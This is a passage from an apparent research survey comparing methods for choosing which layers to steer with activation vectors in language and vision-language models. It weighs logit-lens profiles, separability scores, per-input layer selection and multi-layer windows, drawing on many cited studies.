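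*Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (Xing, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a closer comparison with the omni-modal study. The researchers also used emotion vectors and scaled them to the typical length of the activations at each layer. They gave three models photographs of faces and added a vector at the image tokens, at five depths from about 0.25 to 0.86 of the way through the network. They measured selectivity, which is the change in the log-probability of the added emotion minus the average change for the other five emotions.

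| Study | Model | Steer-best depth |
|---|---|---|
| Raj | Llama 2 7B | 0.35–0.42 |
| Raj | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.39–0.52 |
| Raj | Mistral 7B | 0.42–0.48 |
| Raj | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.63–0.70 |
| Xing and colleagues | Qwen3-VL | 0.25 |
| Xing and colleagues | Ministral-3 | 0.41 |
| Xing and colleagues | InternVL3.5 | 0.50 |

Most of these depths are below 0.48, where the proposed band begins. The main exception is Qwen2.5, whose best layers were 17–19. The best layers for the three emotions in Qwen2.5-Omni, whose language component is based on Qwen2.5, were almost the same, at 17–20. Since the behaviours and the emotions have little in common, the depth of the peak seems to depend more on the model family than on a rule that all transformers share. However, Raj did not scale his vectors to the length of the activations when he compared layers, and doing so might move some of his peaks.

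The vision-language model results agree with the omni-modal study about the last layers. In Qwen3-VL, selectivity was 9.58 at a depth of 0.25, 9.23 at 0.50, 6.89 at 0.67 and 1.30 at 0.86. The other two models also had their weakest effects at the deepest layer tested. But all three were already past their peak at 0.67, which is well inside the proposed band.

The choice of token position may explain why these peaks came so early. *Line of Sight* (2025) also found that steering at image tokens became less effective in deeper layers. When the researchers set all the image tokens' activations to zero after layer 12, the model's text remained just as coherent, which suggests that the model had already moved the image information elsewhere. Wang and colleagues instead steered the end of the prompt and every generated token. These positions feed directly into the output, so an edit there can still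 work in later layers.

The middle layer is therefore a reasonable place to start a search, but not a safe default. Billa found two small models in which steering at the middle layer did nothing, while steering at a layer chosen with the logit lens worked. A search from 0.35 to 0.75 of the model's depth would include the best steering layers for all three omni-modal models and all four of Raj's models. In a 28-layer model, that means testing 11 layers instead of 28. This range would still miss the early peak for weddings in GPT-2-XL, and for image tokens the search should start at about 0.25.

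## The case for measuring each concept and choosing its layer

A search limited to the layers where steering usually works must still try several strengths at each of about ten layers, and it misses any concept whose best layer lies elsewhere. A thorough sweep takes far more runs. The first stage alone of Raj's search, which tries every layer at two strengths, takes 64 steered runs per behaviour in a 32-layer model. Some researchers therefore propose measuring each concept at every layer first, then steering only where the measurements look promising. They argue that depth alone is a poor guide because concepts become steerable at different layers, even within one model.

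### The Linear Accessibility Profile

Billa proposes that a concept will steer at the layers where the model's own unembedding matrix can already turn the activation into the right word. The test needs prompts with a single correct next token, such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday,". At each layer ℓ, the Linear Accessibility Profile records three numbers. The most important is the accuracy of the logit lens:

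A_lin(ℓ) = (1/N) Σ [top token of W_U · LayerNorm(h_ℓ) = t].

N is the number of prompts, W_U is the unembedding matrix, LayerNorm is the rescaling step before it, and t is the correct token. The bracket equals 1 when the top token is correct and 0 otherwise, so if the lens ranks the correct token first for 30 of 100 prompts, A_lin is 0.30. Running each prompt once gives A_lin for every layer. Billa estimates that this takes about one-thirtieth of the compute of a brute-force search over 32 layers.

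The second number is the probe gap,

Δ(ℓ) = A_mlp(ℓ) − A_lin(ℓ).

To get A_mlp, Billa trains a small MLP to adjust the activation before it reaches the unembedding matrix. A large gap means the layer has information about the answer in a form the unembedding matrix can't use directly.

The third is perturbation sensitivity, λ. To compute it, Billa adds a random vector 1% as long as the activation, divides the size of the resulting change in the model's output scores by the vector's length, and averages over ten random vectors. Where λ is high, later layers amplify even small random changes, so steering should have unpredictable effects.

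These are the values for sums such as "2 + 5 =" in Gemma-2-2B, whose layers run from 0 to 25:

| Layer | A_lin | A_mlp | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.000 | 0.880 | 1038 |
| 21 | 0.264 | 0.874 | 807 |
| 23 | 0.686 | 0.886 | 583 |
| 24 | 0.643 | 0.880 | 415 |
| 25 | 0.573 | 0.850 | 1469 |

Billa uses the first two numbers to sort layers into three regimes:

- If A_mlp is low, the concept is absent, and no steering method can work.
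- If A_mlp is high and A_lin is low, the concept is present but not aligned with the output. Difference-of-means vectors should fail here, though Billa suggests that sparse autoencoder features might work.
- If A_lin is high, the concept is aligned with the output, and a difference-of-means vector should work.

For sums, layer 18 is in the second regime and layer 23 is in the third. Billa tested five groups of prompts in this model. The middle layers are in the second regime for sums, geography and sequences. At layer 15, the MLP found these answers more than 70% of the time, and the plain lens never did. The middle layers are closer to the first regime for changes of word form and analogies, because the MLP didn't find half of those answers until layers 19 and 20.

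Billa then tried to redirect prompts about London to Paris. At layer 13, the middle of Gemma-2-2B, the vector left the text unchanged. At layer 22, where A_lin was highest, the model continued "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". In OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, which has 16 layers, steering failed at layer 8 and worked at layer 13. Both successful layers have a normalised depth of nearly 0.9, well beyond the middle-to-late band.

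Billa's description of concepts in the second regime as nonlinearly encoded is too strong. An ordinary linear probe could tell prompts with the target answer from the rest with over 93% accuracy at every layer, including the first, so the information was linearly readable long before A_lin rose. A_lin additionally measures whether the information points towards the right word in the model's output.

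### How well the profile predicts steering

The profile is better at predicting which concepts can be steered than at predicting the best layer for steering them. To compare concepts fairly, Billa built families of prompts with two possible answers each, such as Europe or Asia, using similar sentences and equal numbers of examples. Across 24 such families, the highest A_lin at any layer correlated strongly with the largest steering effect (ρ = 0.86 to 0.91 in five models). In Gemma-2-2B, A_lin for the continent family peaked at 0.41, and steering raised the probability of the target continent by 0.198. For the ancient-or-modern family, A_lin was zero at every layer and steering had no effect.

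Concepts like the last one inflate the correlation, because any measure that is zero for concepts that don't steer will appear predictive. Among families with a peak A_lin above 0.1, the correlation was 0.84 to 0.93 in three of the models but only about 0.5 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B. The correlation also depends on the uniform design. When Billa compared the original, more varied groups of prompts, it was 0.18, which could easily be chance. Predictions will probably be weaker than in the headline results when someone is choosing between quite different concepts.

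Choosing a layer is a separate question. Across the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B and the five original groups, A_lin and the steering effect had a pooled correlation of 0.78. Both tend to rise with depth, so the high correlation could mean only that later layers are better. Controlling for depth reduced the correlation to 0.51, so depth does not explain all of it. The two figures use different types of correlation, so the size of the drop is approximate. For geography alone, the correlation was no longer statistically significant after controlling for depth.

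A more practical test is to compare the recommended layer with one chosen by a fixed rule. The table shows how much steering at each method's chosen layer raised the probability of the target word.

| Prompts | Best of all layers | Highest A_lin | Always layer 24 | Probe-best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.004 |
| Word forms | 0.244 | 0.243 | 0.243 | – |
| Analogies | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.149 | – |
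| Sums | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.120 | 0.113 |
| Geography | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.066 | 0.034 |

The measurement found the best layer or came very close every time, but always steering at the second-to-last layer did just as well for three of the five groups and nearly as well for sums. These results are good evidence against steering at the middle layer or choosing a layer with a trained probe, but weak evidence that each concept needs its own layer. The vectors for word forms and analogies also came from only four and three target prompts, respectively. The rule needs an exception for the last layer, where A_lin is unreliable; without it, the rule selects layer 25 for geography, where steering has 0.1% of the best effect.

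### Separation along the steering vector

A_lin can't be calculated for behaviours such as sycophancy, which have no known answer token. For refusal, Billa instead measured how well the steering vector separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. Across the eight layers tested in a small Llama model, this separation had a correlation of 0.945 with the steering effect.

Hundia and colleagues use a similar measure, the discriminability index d′. They draw a line through the average positive activation and the average negative activation, and find each training example's position along it. If P⁺ and P⁻ are the positions of the positive and negative examples, then

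d′ = |mean(P⁺) − mean(P⁻)| / √(½ [var(P⁺) + var(P⁻)]).

d′ is the distance between the two averages divided by the typical spread around them. With the averages at −1 and +1, a standard deviation of 0.5 in both groups gives d′ = 2/0.5 = 4, and a standard deviation of 1 gives d′ = 2. The calculation uses the same activations as the steering vector, so it needs no further runs of the model.

The tests of d′ covered five behaviours in three models and searched layers 10–31. In the table, "Top layer" means steering only at the layer with the highest d′, which took 5 runs, one per strength. "Top three" means trying the three layers with the highest d′ and keeping whichever did best on validation data, which took 15 runs. A full sweep took 110 runs. The percentages are the median share of the best layer's improvement that each method achieved.

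| Output and source of the vector | Top layer | Top three |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, answer letter | 83% | 97% |
| Open text, average over the response | 89% | 100% |
| Open text, last token of the prompt | 80% | 99% |
| Open text, last token of the response | 33% | 90% |

The same layer rule can therefore work well or badly depending on how the vector was made. Some individual results are also much worse than the medians. On multiple-choice questions about hallucination, Gemma-2-9B scored 0.32 without steering, 0.76 with the best of the top three layers and 0.96 with the best layer overall. The main comparison is with the full sweep, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit a fixed middle layer would have recovered. If many layers steer well, three reasonable guesses at the layer might also get most of the benefit.

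d′ works even though Billa's trained probe led to poor choices of layer, because d′ measures separation along the vector that will be added. A probe also measures separation, but it can use any direction in a space of thousands of dimensions, including one with no influence on the output. d′ also keeps rising after a classifier's accuracy has reached 100%, so it can rank layers that a probe would score equally.

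Separation can also be used to filter layers. *In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) uses each layer's steering vector to classify the examples it was computed from, and steers every layer where the F1 score exceeds 0.7. (F1 combines the share of positive examples that a classifier finds with the share of its positive classifications that are right.) In Gemma-2-2B, steering became less effective once the threshold passed about 0.8, because too few layers qualified. The full method had a better average rank than three competitors across six models and seven datasets, but it also adjusts the steering strength for each token, so the result can't be credited to the layer filter alone. *Selective Steering* (2026) uses a simpler filter, steering only the layers where the positive and negative averages fall on opposite sides of zero.

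### Agreement or spread among the examples

Separation treats the positive and negative examples as two groups, but we can also measure whether the individual pairs all differ in the same direction. In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made 500 pairs for each of 20 concepts and subtracted one example's activations from the other's at the last token of the prompt. For each layer, they then computed the average cosine similarity between these difference vectors, which is 1 if they all point the same way.

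They used it to narrow a search over layers and strengths, with a language model judging the steered text. Keeping only the 15 layers with the most agreement cut the average number of trials needed to come within 5% of the best result from 13.7 to 8.2. Final quality hardly changed overall, but the restriction noticeably reduced it in 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, by 10.8 points out of 100 in the worst case. This supports measuring each concept to shorten a sweep rather than replace it, because 15 layers are still more than half of those in Gemma-2-2B.

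The same vectors help explain why some concepts are hard to steer at any layer. For these concepts, pairs that share a question give similar directions, but the direction changes from one question to the next, so no single vector suits every prompt. Robertson and colleagues found that such concepts took longer to tune (a correlation of 0.44) and steered less well in the end (−0.46).

*TOPOSTEER* (Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues, 2026) does almost the opposite, favouring layers where the pairs differ most from one another. It treats each pair's difference vector as a point and connects the points with a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the shortest total length. For example, the points (0, 0), (3, 0) and (3, 4) are 3, 4 and 5 apart, so the tree uses the links of 3 and 4 and has length 7. Moving all three points by the same amount changes their average but not the tree's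 length, so the length doesn't measure the average difference, which is the steering vector.

This score can disagree with d′. Suppose the activations are one-dimensional and there are three pairs, each with one example above zero and the other equally far below it.

| | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference within each pair | 3, 4, 5 | 1, 4, 7 |
| Steering vector (average difference) | 4 | 4 |
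| Spanning-tree length | 2 | 6 |
| d′ | 9.8 | 3.3 |

The steering vector is the same at both layers. Choosing by d′ selects layer A, where the pairs are more consistent, and TopoSteer selects layer B. (TopoSteer first rescales the activations to a standard spread, which changes the tree lengths to 0.98 and 2.56 but not their order.)

Nguyen and colleagues prove that the two scores can rank layers in opposite orders, but they don't prove that a longer tree should mean better steering, so the case for TopoSteer depends on its results. They also warn that a tree with one very long link may indicate two groups of examples that differ in different ways, in which case the average represents neither group.

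They steered one, two or three layers at once in five models, using six personality traits and yes-or-no questions. That makes 15 comparisons between methods, each averaged over the six traits. TopoSteer beat a pure separability score in 12 of them, tied in two and lost one. This separability score is closely related to d′. In terms of d′ it equals

D = d′² / (d′² + 4),

so on the same activations the two always rank layers in the same order. It did worse than randomly chosen layers in 10 of the 15 comparisons, which is hard to square with Hundia and colleagues' results. One possible reason is that Nguyen and colleagues kept the strength at 1, whereas Hundia and colleagues tried five strengths at each layer and kept the best.

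The results against LayerNavigator, a rival method that adds a measure of agreement to separability, are much closer. Nguyen and colleagues report that TopoSteer won 10 of 15 comparisons, counting the better of its two versions each time. The standard version won seven, tied one and lost seven. The largest gains, of 7 to 14 percentage points in Qwen2.5-3B, came from the other version, which rescales every difference vector to the same length so that only the directions matter. A method that tests layers on labelled prompts and then chooses them for each input scored higher than TopoSteer on average (81.3% against 78.9%) but took about twice as long.

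The second version of TopoSteer also conflicts with Robertson and colleagues' measure. When all the vectors have the same length, a longer tree means that neighbouring vectors point in less similar directions, which one method rewards and the other penalises. The two studies used different models and tasks, and nobody has yet compared the methods on the same ones. A measurement that takes little compute can evidently help, but these studies support different ones.

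### Writing the answer without changing the concept

Several of these successes have another possible explanation. Near the output, a vector for Paris may raise the score of the word "Paris" without changing the model's representation of Big Ben's location. If we choose a layer by measuring alignment with the output, we are especially likely to choose one where this happens.

Billa's explanation of why A_lin works makes the concern more serious. Write C for the last two steps of the model, the rescaling and the unembedding matrix. If C is roughly linear, then adding a vector d to an activation h gives

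C(h + d) ≈ C(h) + C(d).

Steering should therefore succeed when C(d) gives the target word a high score, and in three models that score correlated with the steering effect at 0.73 to 0.84. The score also explains why steering did almost nothing for odd and even numbers, even though A_lin reached 0.27. When Billa applied C to the vector, more than 13,000 tokens ranked above "odd".

This argument explains why a vector changes a one-word answer at some layers and not at others. It does not show that the vector changes the concept, because it leaves out what the remaining layers compute. The argument would also hold for a vector that only raised the score of "Paris".

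Steering in general does not require alignment with the output either. In the omni-modal experiments, steering toward joy worked best a few layers before the emotion words rose in the logit lens, so later layers must have turned the change into joyful text.

Billa's other results don't rule out the possibility that the vector only raised the score for "Paris". The steered model wrote "the heart of" before "Paris", so the vector didn't force the word out at once, but a higher score could still have led the model to choose "Paris" when a city name was due. The mention of France afterwards is weak evidence, because by then "Paris" was already in the text the model was continuing. Steering disturbed unrelated prompts only slightly, but that is equally compatible with a raised score, since a word that starts out extremely unlikely usually stays unlikely.

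The clearest case of a vector that makes a model write a particular word comes from *Small Vectors, Big Effects*. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors that improve a model's answers to maths problems. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the vector for the last layer mainly made the model start its answer with "To". Without the vector, adding "To" to the end of each prompt raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the vector's gain.

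By the end of the network, the average effects of vectors at earlier layers resembled one another (cosine similarities of at least 0.75) but not the effect of the last-layer vector (about 0.21). Even the second-to-last layer's vector did more than promote an opening word, though it acted mostly through the final MLP and hardly changed what attention copied from the text. Layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B, which Billa's rule often selects, is also second to last. If it behaves the same way, steering there could change how the model phrases its answer but would come too late to change which facts it looks up.

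Increasing the steering strength makes the problem worse. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* shows mathematically that, at very high strengths, the output scores stop depending on the prompt and approach the scores that the unembedding matrix gives to the steering vector itself. In an example from *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025), a model steered with a sparse autoencoder feature for hair wrote a sensible sentence about a girl's messy hair at a suitable strength, but repeated "hair" over and over at a higher one.

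Arad and colleagues nevertheless provide the best support for Billa's emphasis on the output. They scored each feature by whether amplifying it in a neutral prompt made its associated words more likely. High-scoring features steered better, even when the comparison included only late layers. Their main measure counts those same words in the steered text, so it can't distinguish writing a word from changing a concept. But selecting features this way also raised the AxBench score, which a language model assigns by judging the steered text, from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. Difference-of-means vectors scored 0.322 there at layer 20 and only 0.158 at layer 31, so moving closer to the output made them less effective for open text.

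The objection also applies to TopoSteer's largest gains. For conscientiousness in Qwen2.5-3B, its directions-only version chose the last three layers, 33–35, and raised the probability of the matching answer to 85%, compared with 52% for LayerNavigator, which chose layers 21–23. A fixed vector added this late shifts the balance between "Yes" and "No" by a similar amount for every question. If the model had a general bias towards one answer, correcting it could raise the score without making the model more conscientious. This is possible even though the training pairs contained equal numbers of "Yes" and "No" answers, which means the vector was not simply a vector for "Yes".

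A better test would use a prompt whose answer follows from the concept but is a different word. For a vector that steers towards Paris, the prompt could be "The main language of the city where Big Ben stands is". If the vector has changed the city that the model is reasoning about, "French" should become more likely as the next word. If it has only raised the score of "Paris", the model should still output "English", or it may output "Paris", which doesn't answer the question. Another option is the add-and-subtract test, which adds the vector at layer 22 and subtracts it just before the output. Any remaining effect can't come from the vector's direct contribution to the word's score.

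## The case that no single layer is best

The methods so far all pick one or a few layers for each concept and use them for every prompt. Some researchers doubt that any single layer is best. A concept may form over many layers and at more than one depth, the best layers may vary from prompt to prompt, and later layers may undo an edit made at a single layer. Each of these claims needs its own evidence. For example, a concept could form gradually and still have one layer where steering works far better than anywhere else.

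### Concept Allocation Zones

Henry tracked how seven concepts form across the layers of 35 models ranging from 70 million to 14 billion parameters. The concepts were credibility, certainty, causation, temporal order, sentiment, negation and moral valence, each with 250 pairs of contrasting texts. In the second version of the paper, from August 2026, Henry retracts several claims from the first. The results below come from the second version unless noted.

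Henry calculates three numbers at each layer. Separation is the distance between the average activations of the two groups of texts, A and B, divided by the typical spread within the groups:

S(l) = |mean_A − mean_B| / √(½ [var_A + var_B]).

The numerator is the length of the difference-of-means steering vector. Each variance is summed over all dimensions of the activations, whereas d′ includes only the spread along the steering vector. So two layers with the same S can differ in how cleanly they separate the groups.

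Coherence is the share of the total variance, with both groups pooled, that lies along the direction in which the activations vary most. That direction probably represents the concept if separation is also high, and it represents something else if separation is low. Velocity is the change in separation from one layer to the next, after smoothing over three layers. It is positive while the concept is forming.

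A Concept Allocation Zone is a stretch of layers around a peak in separation, bounded by the dips on either side. Many concepts have more than one. In Pythia-1.4B, separation for temporal order peaks at layers 4 and 12 of 24, and in OPT-2.7B, separation for causation peaks at layers 1, 4 and 23 of 32. Concepts average 2.20 zones per model, down from 3.4 in the first version. Where a concept had an early and a late peak, the steering vectors at the two peaks had an average cosine similarity of only 0.12 to 0.41, depending on the concept, so a vector made at one peak may work poorly at the other.

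The number of zones depends on the minimum height a peak must have to count. In GPT-2-XL, lowering that minimum from 10% to 0.5% of the maximum separation raised the total number of zones for the seven concepts from 7 to 10. The method also assigns every layer to a zone, so a zone can be very wide. In GPT-2-XL, causation's only zone covers all 48 layers.

In Pythia, GPT-2 and OPT models, a concept's direction persists through all the layers after it forms, and removing it works about equally well at any of them. Henry calls this redundant encoding. Removal did the least damage to the model's other abilities in late layers, so the best place to intervene was after the zone, not in the middle of it as Henry had predicted. In Qwen and Gemma models, which have sparse encoding, the choice of layer matters more. The two groups also differ in age and design, so the type of encoding may not cause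 the difference. The second version of the paper withdraws the claim that a model's separation curves could be used to predict its type of encoding.

If the same were true of steering, a layer search would be wasted effort in some models and necessary in others, but Henry's tests can't establish this because none of them added a vector. A model could lose a concept equally well when a direction is removed at any of many layers, yet respond to an added vector at only a few. The geometric tests remove a direction at one layer and measure how much less the two groups of activations separate afterwards. The gap between the groups' averages disappears by construction at the edited layer, so only the effect on later layers is informative. In a small behavioural test, removing the direction at a peak suppressed the concept no more than removing it at a matched control layer.

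None of Henry's seven predictions held up. One of them, that concepts form in a similar order in different models, matters for the idea of a shared steering band. The first version reported a typical rank correlation of 0.47 with the average order, but a recalculation gave 0.05. A companion study with 17 concepts found 0.40, so the question is still open.

### Different layers for different inputs

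Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026), in *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, looked for the best layers for each input separately. They steered Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Aya-Expanse-8B on yes-or-no questions about six traits, such as a desire to create allies. For each question, they tried all 4,960 sets of three layers and kept the set that most raised the probability of the answer matching the trait, such as "No" for the statement "I hate helping others".

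For each trait in each model, the best sets drew on 8 to 17 different layers. This exaggerates the variation, because for 33% of questions in Llama and 61% in Aya, the best set included one of the first three layers, which have almost no effect. In those cases, the other two layers were enough. The vectors at layers 13–19 also point in similar directions, so neighbouring layers can often replace one another. When Nelwan and Wicaksono steered only one layer, the best choice varied among 3 to 7 layers per trait in Llama and 4 to 12 in Aya.

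The table shows how much steering three layers raised the probability of the matching answer, in percentage points averaged over the six traits. It leaves out questions where the model already assigned that answer a probability of at least 99%.

| How the three layers were chosen | Llama | Aya |
|---|---|---|
| One set for all questions, without using the answers (LayerNavigator) | 20.1 | 0.6 |
| One set for all questions, using the answers | 24.1 | 14.6 |
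| The best set for a different question with the same answer | 29.0 | 14.9 |
| A set predicted from the prompt | 30.3 | 15.1 |
| The best set for each question, using its answer | 32.5 | 21.7 |

Using the best set of layers for each question beats using one set for all questions by 8.4 points in Llama and 7.1 in Aya. A better single set might exist, though, because Nelwan and Wicaksono built theirs from the three layers with the largest average individual effects and did not search all combinations.

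In Llama, more than half of the advantage remains when the layers chosen for one question are used on another with the same answer. Using layers from a question with the opposite answer works much worse. For the trait of wanting to maximise impact, a question's own best layers added 33 points, layers from a question with the same answer added 30, and layers from one with the opposite answer added 13. Much of the apparent variation between inputs in Llama is therefore a difference between layers that favour "Yes" and layers that favour "No". Two fixed sets, one for each answer, might do nearly as well as choosing layers for each question. In Aya, layers taken from another question did hardly better than the single set, so more of the variation there seems specific to the individual question.

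The best sets can't be used in practice, because finding them requires knowing the right answer, which would make steering unnecessary. Nelwan and Wicaksono therefore trained a small network to rank the layers from an embedding of the prompt, a list of numbers that summarises its meaning. It recovered 93% of the best sets' gain in Llama and 65% in Aya (averaging each trait's percentage). The network needs the right answers for training but not for use, and each trait in each model requires its own network. In Aya it did only about as well as the single set chosen using the answers.

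The models strongly favoured the wrong answer on 206 test questions, and on 155 of these, none of the methods for selecting layers changed the answer. A larger steering strength might have worked, but the experiment used only two preset schedules of strength.

### Edits that fade

In *Stories in Space*, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct read short stories and rated how happy or sad they were. The researchers steered the model with the weights of a linear probe for happiness and used other probes to follow the effect through the network. An edit at layer 8 alone faded and did not change the model's ratings, while an edit across layers 7–14 lasted to the output.

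The researchers conclude that later layers corrected the edit, a process known as self-repair. Another possibility is that the added vector was still in the residual stream, but later probes and later layers read happiness from a different direction. Each layer has its own probe, and the direction that represents a concept can change with depth, as Henry's comparison of early and late peaks shows. One could distinguish between these explanations by checking whether the later layers' outputs point against the added vector.

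The type of vector also matters. In the same model, adding a difference-of-means vector at a single layer changed the ratings. The fading is therefore good evidence against steering with probe weights at one layer, but it doesn't show that single-layer edits fade in general.

### Recovery in mid-answer

A model can also recover from steering as it writes. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five models to explain everyday topics while using a sparse autoencoder feature to steer them towards something irrelevant. In one example, they steered Llama-3.3-70B towards body positions while it was explaining how to calculate probability. It began with standing, sitting and lying, wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!", and then gave a mostly sensible explanation, although the steering was still on.

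Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of its answers, and in 3.8% the new attempt was better than the first. The four smaller models restarted and improved in under 1%. None of the 7,892 answers without steering contained a restart. The count includes only explicit restarts, not any answers that drifted back on topic without comment.

Unlike the repair that *Stories in Space* describes, this recovery depends largely on the text. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered model the beginning of an off-topic answer, it restarted 7–13.5% of the time, compared with 2–3% for the steered model in a matched test. About 95% of the unsteered model's restarts succeeded, compared with about 50% under steering. The off-topic words alone can trigger a restart, and steering seems to make one less likely.

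What keeps the model on topic afterwards is less clear. Under continued steering, answers scored 8.7 out of 100 for relevance with no earlier text, 30.4 after an on-topic passage, and 54.5 after the model's own correction. Recent on-topic text accounts for about half of the improvement. The wording of the correction might explain the rest, or the model might be using an internal mechanism to resist the steering.

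The experiment shows that an edit can succeed in all the layers that produce the first words of an answer and still fail later. It doesn't show whether steering several layers would prevent recovery, because all of this steering took place at one layer. The instruction to "stop and force yourself to get back on track" raised the restart rate from 7.4% to 31.7%, so the prompt can affect how long steering lasts.

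### Steering a window of layers

Some researchers respond to these difficulties by steering several neighbouring layers. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, did this for deception, sycophancy and awareness of high stakes in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They steered each layer alone while the model read a transcript without the behaviour, and measured how far this moved the model towards judging the behaviour present. The effect was spread over neighbouring layers, so they chose the five consecutive layers with the largest total effect.

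The windows were layers 11–15 for deception and layers 6–10 for sycophancy and high stakes, or normalised depths of 0.35–0.48 and 0.19–0.32. Using a window therefore still requires choosing where to put it, and here the right location depended on the behaviour. Both windows lie almost entirely before the middle-to-late band, and the one for sycophancy and high stakes ends nine or ten layers before the layers where probes did best.

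Steering changed the model's judgements of transcripts much more than its own writing, where the behaviour hardly changed in most tests. The largest exception was sycophancy, where a difference-of-means vector at a strength of 1 raised the score from about 1 to 9.7 out of 10. But coherence was 2.9 out of 10, compared with 9.7 at half the strength. Bajwa and Poesio don't report how the best single layer would have done, so their results support their choice of window but don't show that a window works better than a single layer.

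In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber (2026) steered a Llama model between anger and joy using the three layers where a probe's accuracy rose most from the previous layer. They used three because the largest single jump might be noise. The layers need not be adjacent, and this selection method is close to choosing by Henry's velocity.

### Comparing edits of equal size

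Steering more layers usually means making a larger edit. If K layers each add a vector of length s, and the vectors have an average cosine similarity of c, the length of the total addition is

s √(K + K(K − 1)c),

ignoring whatever the layers in between do. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the vectors at layers 13–19 have an average similarity of 0.65. Steering three of these layers therefore adds √(3 + 6 × 0.65) = 2.6 times as much as steering one. A single-layer edit might work just as well if it were 2.6 times as strong.

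Nelwan and Wicaksono partly controlled for this by repeating their experiment with each vector divided by √K. That keeps the total constant only if the vectors are at right angles. With a similarity of 0.65, three layers still add about 1.5 times as much as one. Even so, the correction reduced the advantage of choosing the best set for each question, rather than using the single set, from 8.4 to 3.5 points in Llama and from 7.1 to 4.1 in Aya. Some of that advantage evidently depended on making a large edit.

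The same objection applies to *Stories in Space*, which compared an edit at one layer with edits at eight and doesn't report matching their total size. It also applies to the four-layer result for joy, which used the full strength at every layer. Matching the total size would not make these comparisons completely fair, because later layers amplify changes made at some depths more than at others. The edits should also have equal side effects.

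Side effects can grow quickly with the number of layers steered. Nelwan and Wicaksono had the steered models explain their answers and counted how often the text became far less fluent. Nearly all the severe cases came from one trait in Llama, which had 30 with three layers, 261 with four and 624 with five. Steering more layers can also make the answers worse. For questions about consciousness, Llama gave the matching answer a probability of 82% without steering. Using the single set chosen with the answers, steering one layer raised this to 89%, but steering three lowered it to 74%.

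A system can avoid some of this damage by adding layers only while they help. Nelwan and Wicaksono's full system predicts which answer matches the trait, adds layers in ranked order, and stops when another layer no longer raises that answer's probability. It used an average of 2.6 layers in Llama and 1.8 in Aya, and kept essentially all the gain from always steering three, with less loss of fluency in Llama. This supports using a different number of layers for each input, but the study did not try one layer at a higher strength. A fairer test would tune the strength of the best single layer and of the window separately until both reduce fluency equally, then compare how much each changes the model's behaviour.

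## Whether the kind of target explains the conflicting layer sweeps

The best layer to steer has varied widely between layer sweeps. Steering toward joy worked best in the middle-to-late layers of the omni-modal models, steering next-token facts worked best near the output in Billa's experiments, and adding the wedding vector worked best near the input of GPT-2-XL. One sweep found peaks near both ends of the same model. Wang and Koehn (2026), in *Strengthening Target-Language Features*, gave Gemma-3-12B commonsense questions in nine languages and tried to improve its answers by strengthening sparse autoencoder features associated with each language. Steering layer 6 raised accuracy by 13.9 percentage points, and steering layer 47, the last layer, raised it by 13.4.

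Layer sweeps could conflict because they target different kinds of concepts, since a fact, a personality trait and the language of a reply may become steerable at different depths. They could also conflict because training puts the same concept at different depths in different models, or because researchers measure success differently.

### The kind of target

If the best layer depends on the target, steering should work best at different depths for different targets in the same model. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared truthfulness and sentiment at ten depths in three models. They measured how much steering widened the gap in likelihood between the true answer to a question and the best false one for truthfulness, and how much it raised the odds of positive words over negative words for sentiment. The table shows some of the layers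 they tested in Llama-3.1-8B, where the difference-of-means vector was always 10% as long as the activation. The two steering columns have different units, so values are comparable only within a column.

| Layer | Normalised depth | Truthfulness: steering | Truthfulness: probe | Sentiment: steering | Sentiment: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.13 | −0.016 | 0.886 | 0.071 | 0.915 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.455 | 0.946 | 0.300 | 0.971 |
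| 14 | 0.45 | 0.333 | 0.960 | 0.849 | 0.980 |
| 16 | 0.52 | 0.194 | 0.959 | 1.109 | 0.977 |
| 20 | 0.65 | 0.065 | 0.948 | 1.097 | 0.970 |
| 28 | 0.90 | 0.011 | 0.937 | 1.135 | 0.964 |

Steering for truthfulness worked best at layer 10 and had almost no effect by layer 28, while steering for sentiment reached nearly its full effect at layer 16 and stayed about as effective at later layers. The contrast was similar in Qwen3.5-9B, where truthfulness peaked at layer 14 and sentiment was still rising at layer 28, the deepest layer tested. In Gemma-3-12B, both peaked near the middle, at layers 21 and 24 of 48.

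In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) compared steering the language of a reply with steering its length. They steered four Llama and Qwen models at four layers each, with five strengths per layer. Steering towards short replies generally worked well at the second-earliest of the four layers, although Qwen2.5-32B did slightly better at layer 44 than at layer 28. Steering towards another language worked best in earlier layers and scored close to zero at the latest layer tested, whatever the strength.

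These scores are the harmonic mean of success and relevance, which is low if either is low. A model that always switches language (1.0) but writes mostly nonsense (0.1) scores only 0.18. The vectors all had length 1 before scaling, which makes edits in late layers relatively small and may explain part of the failure at the latest layer. It can't explain the difference between the two targets, because Kang and colleagues tested both with the same strengths.

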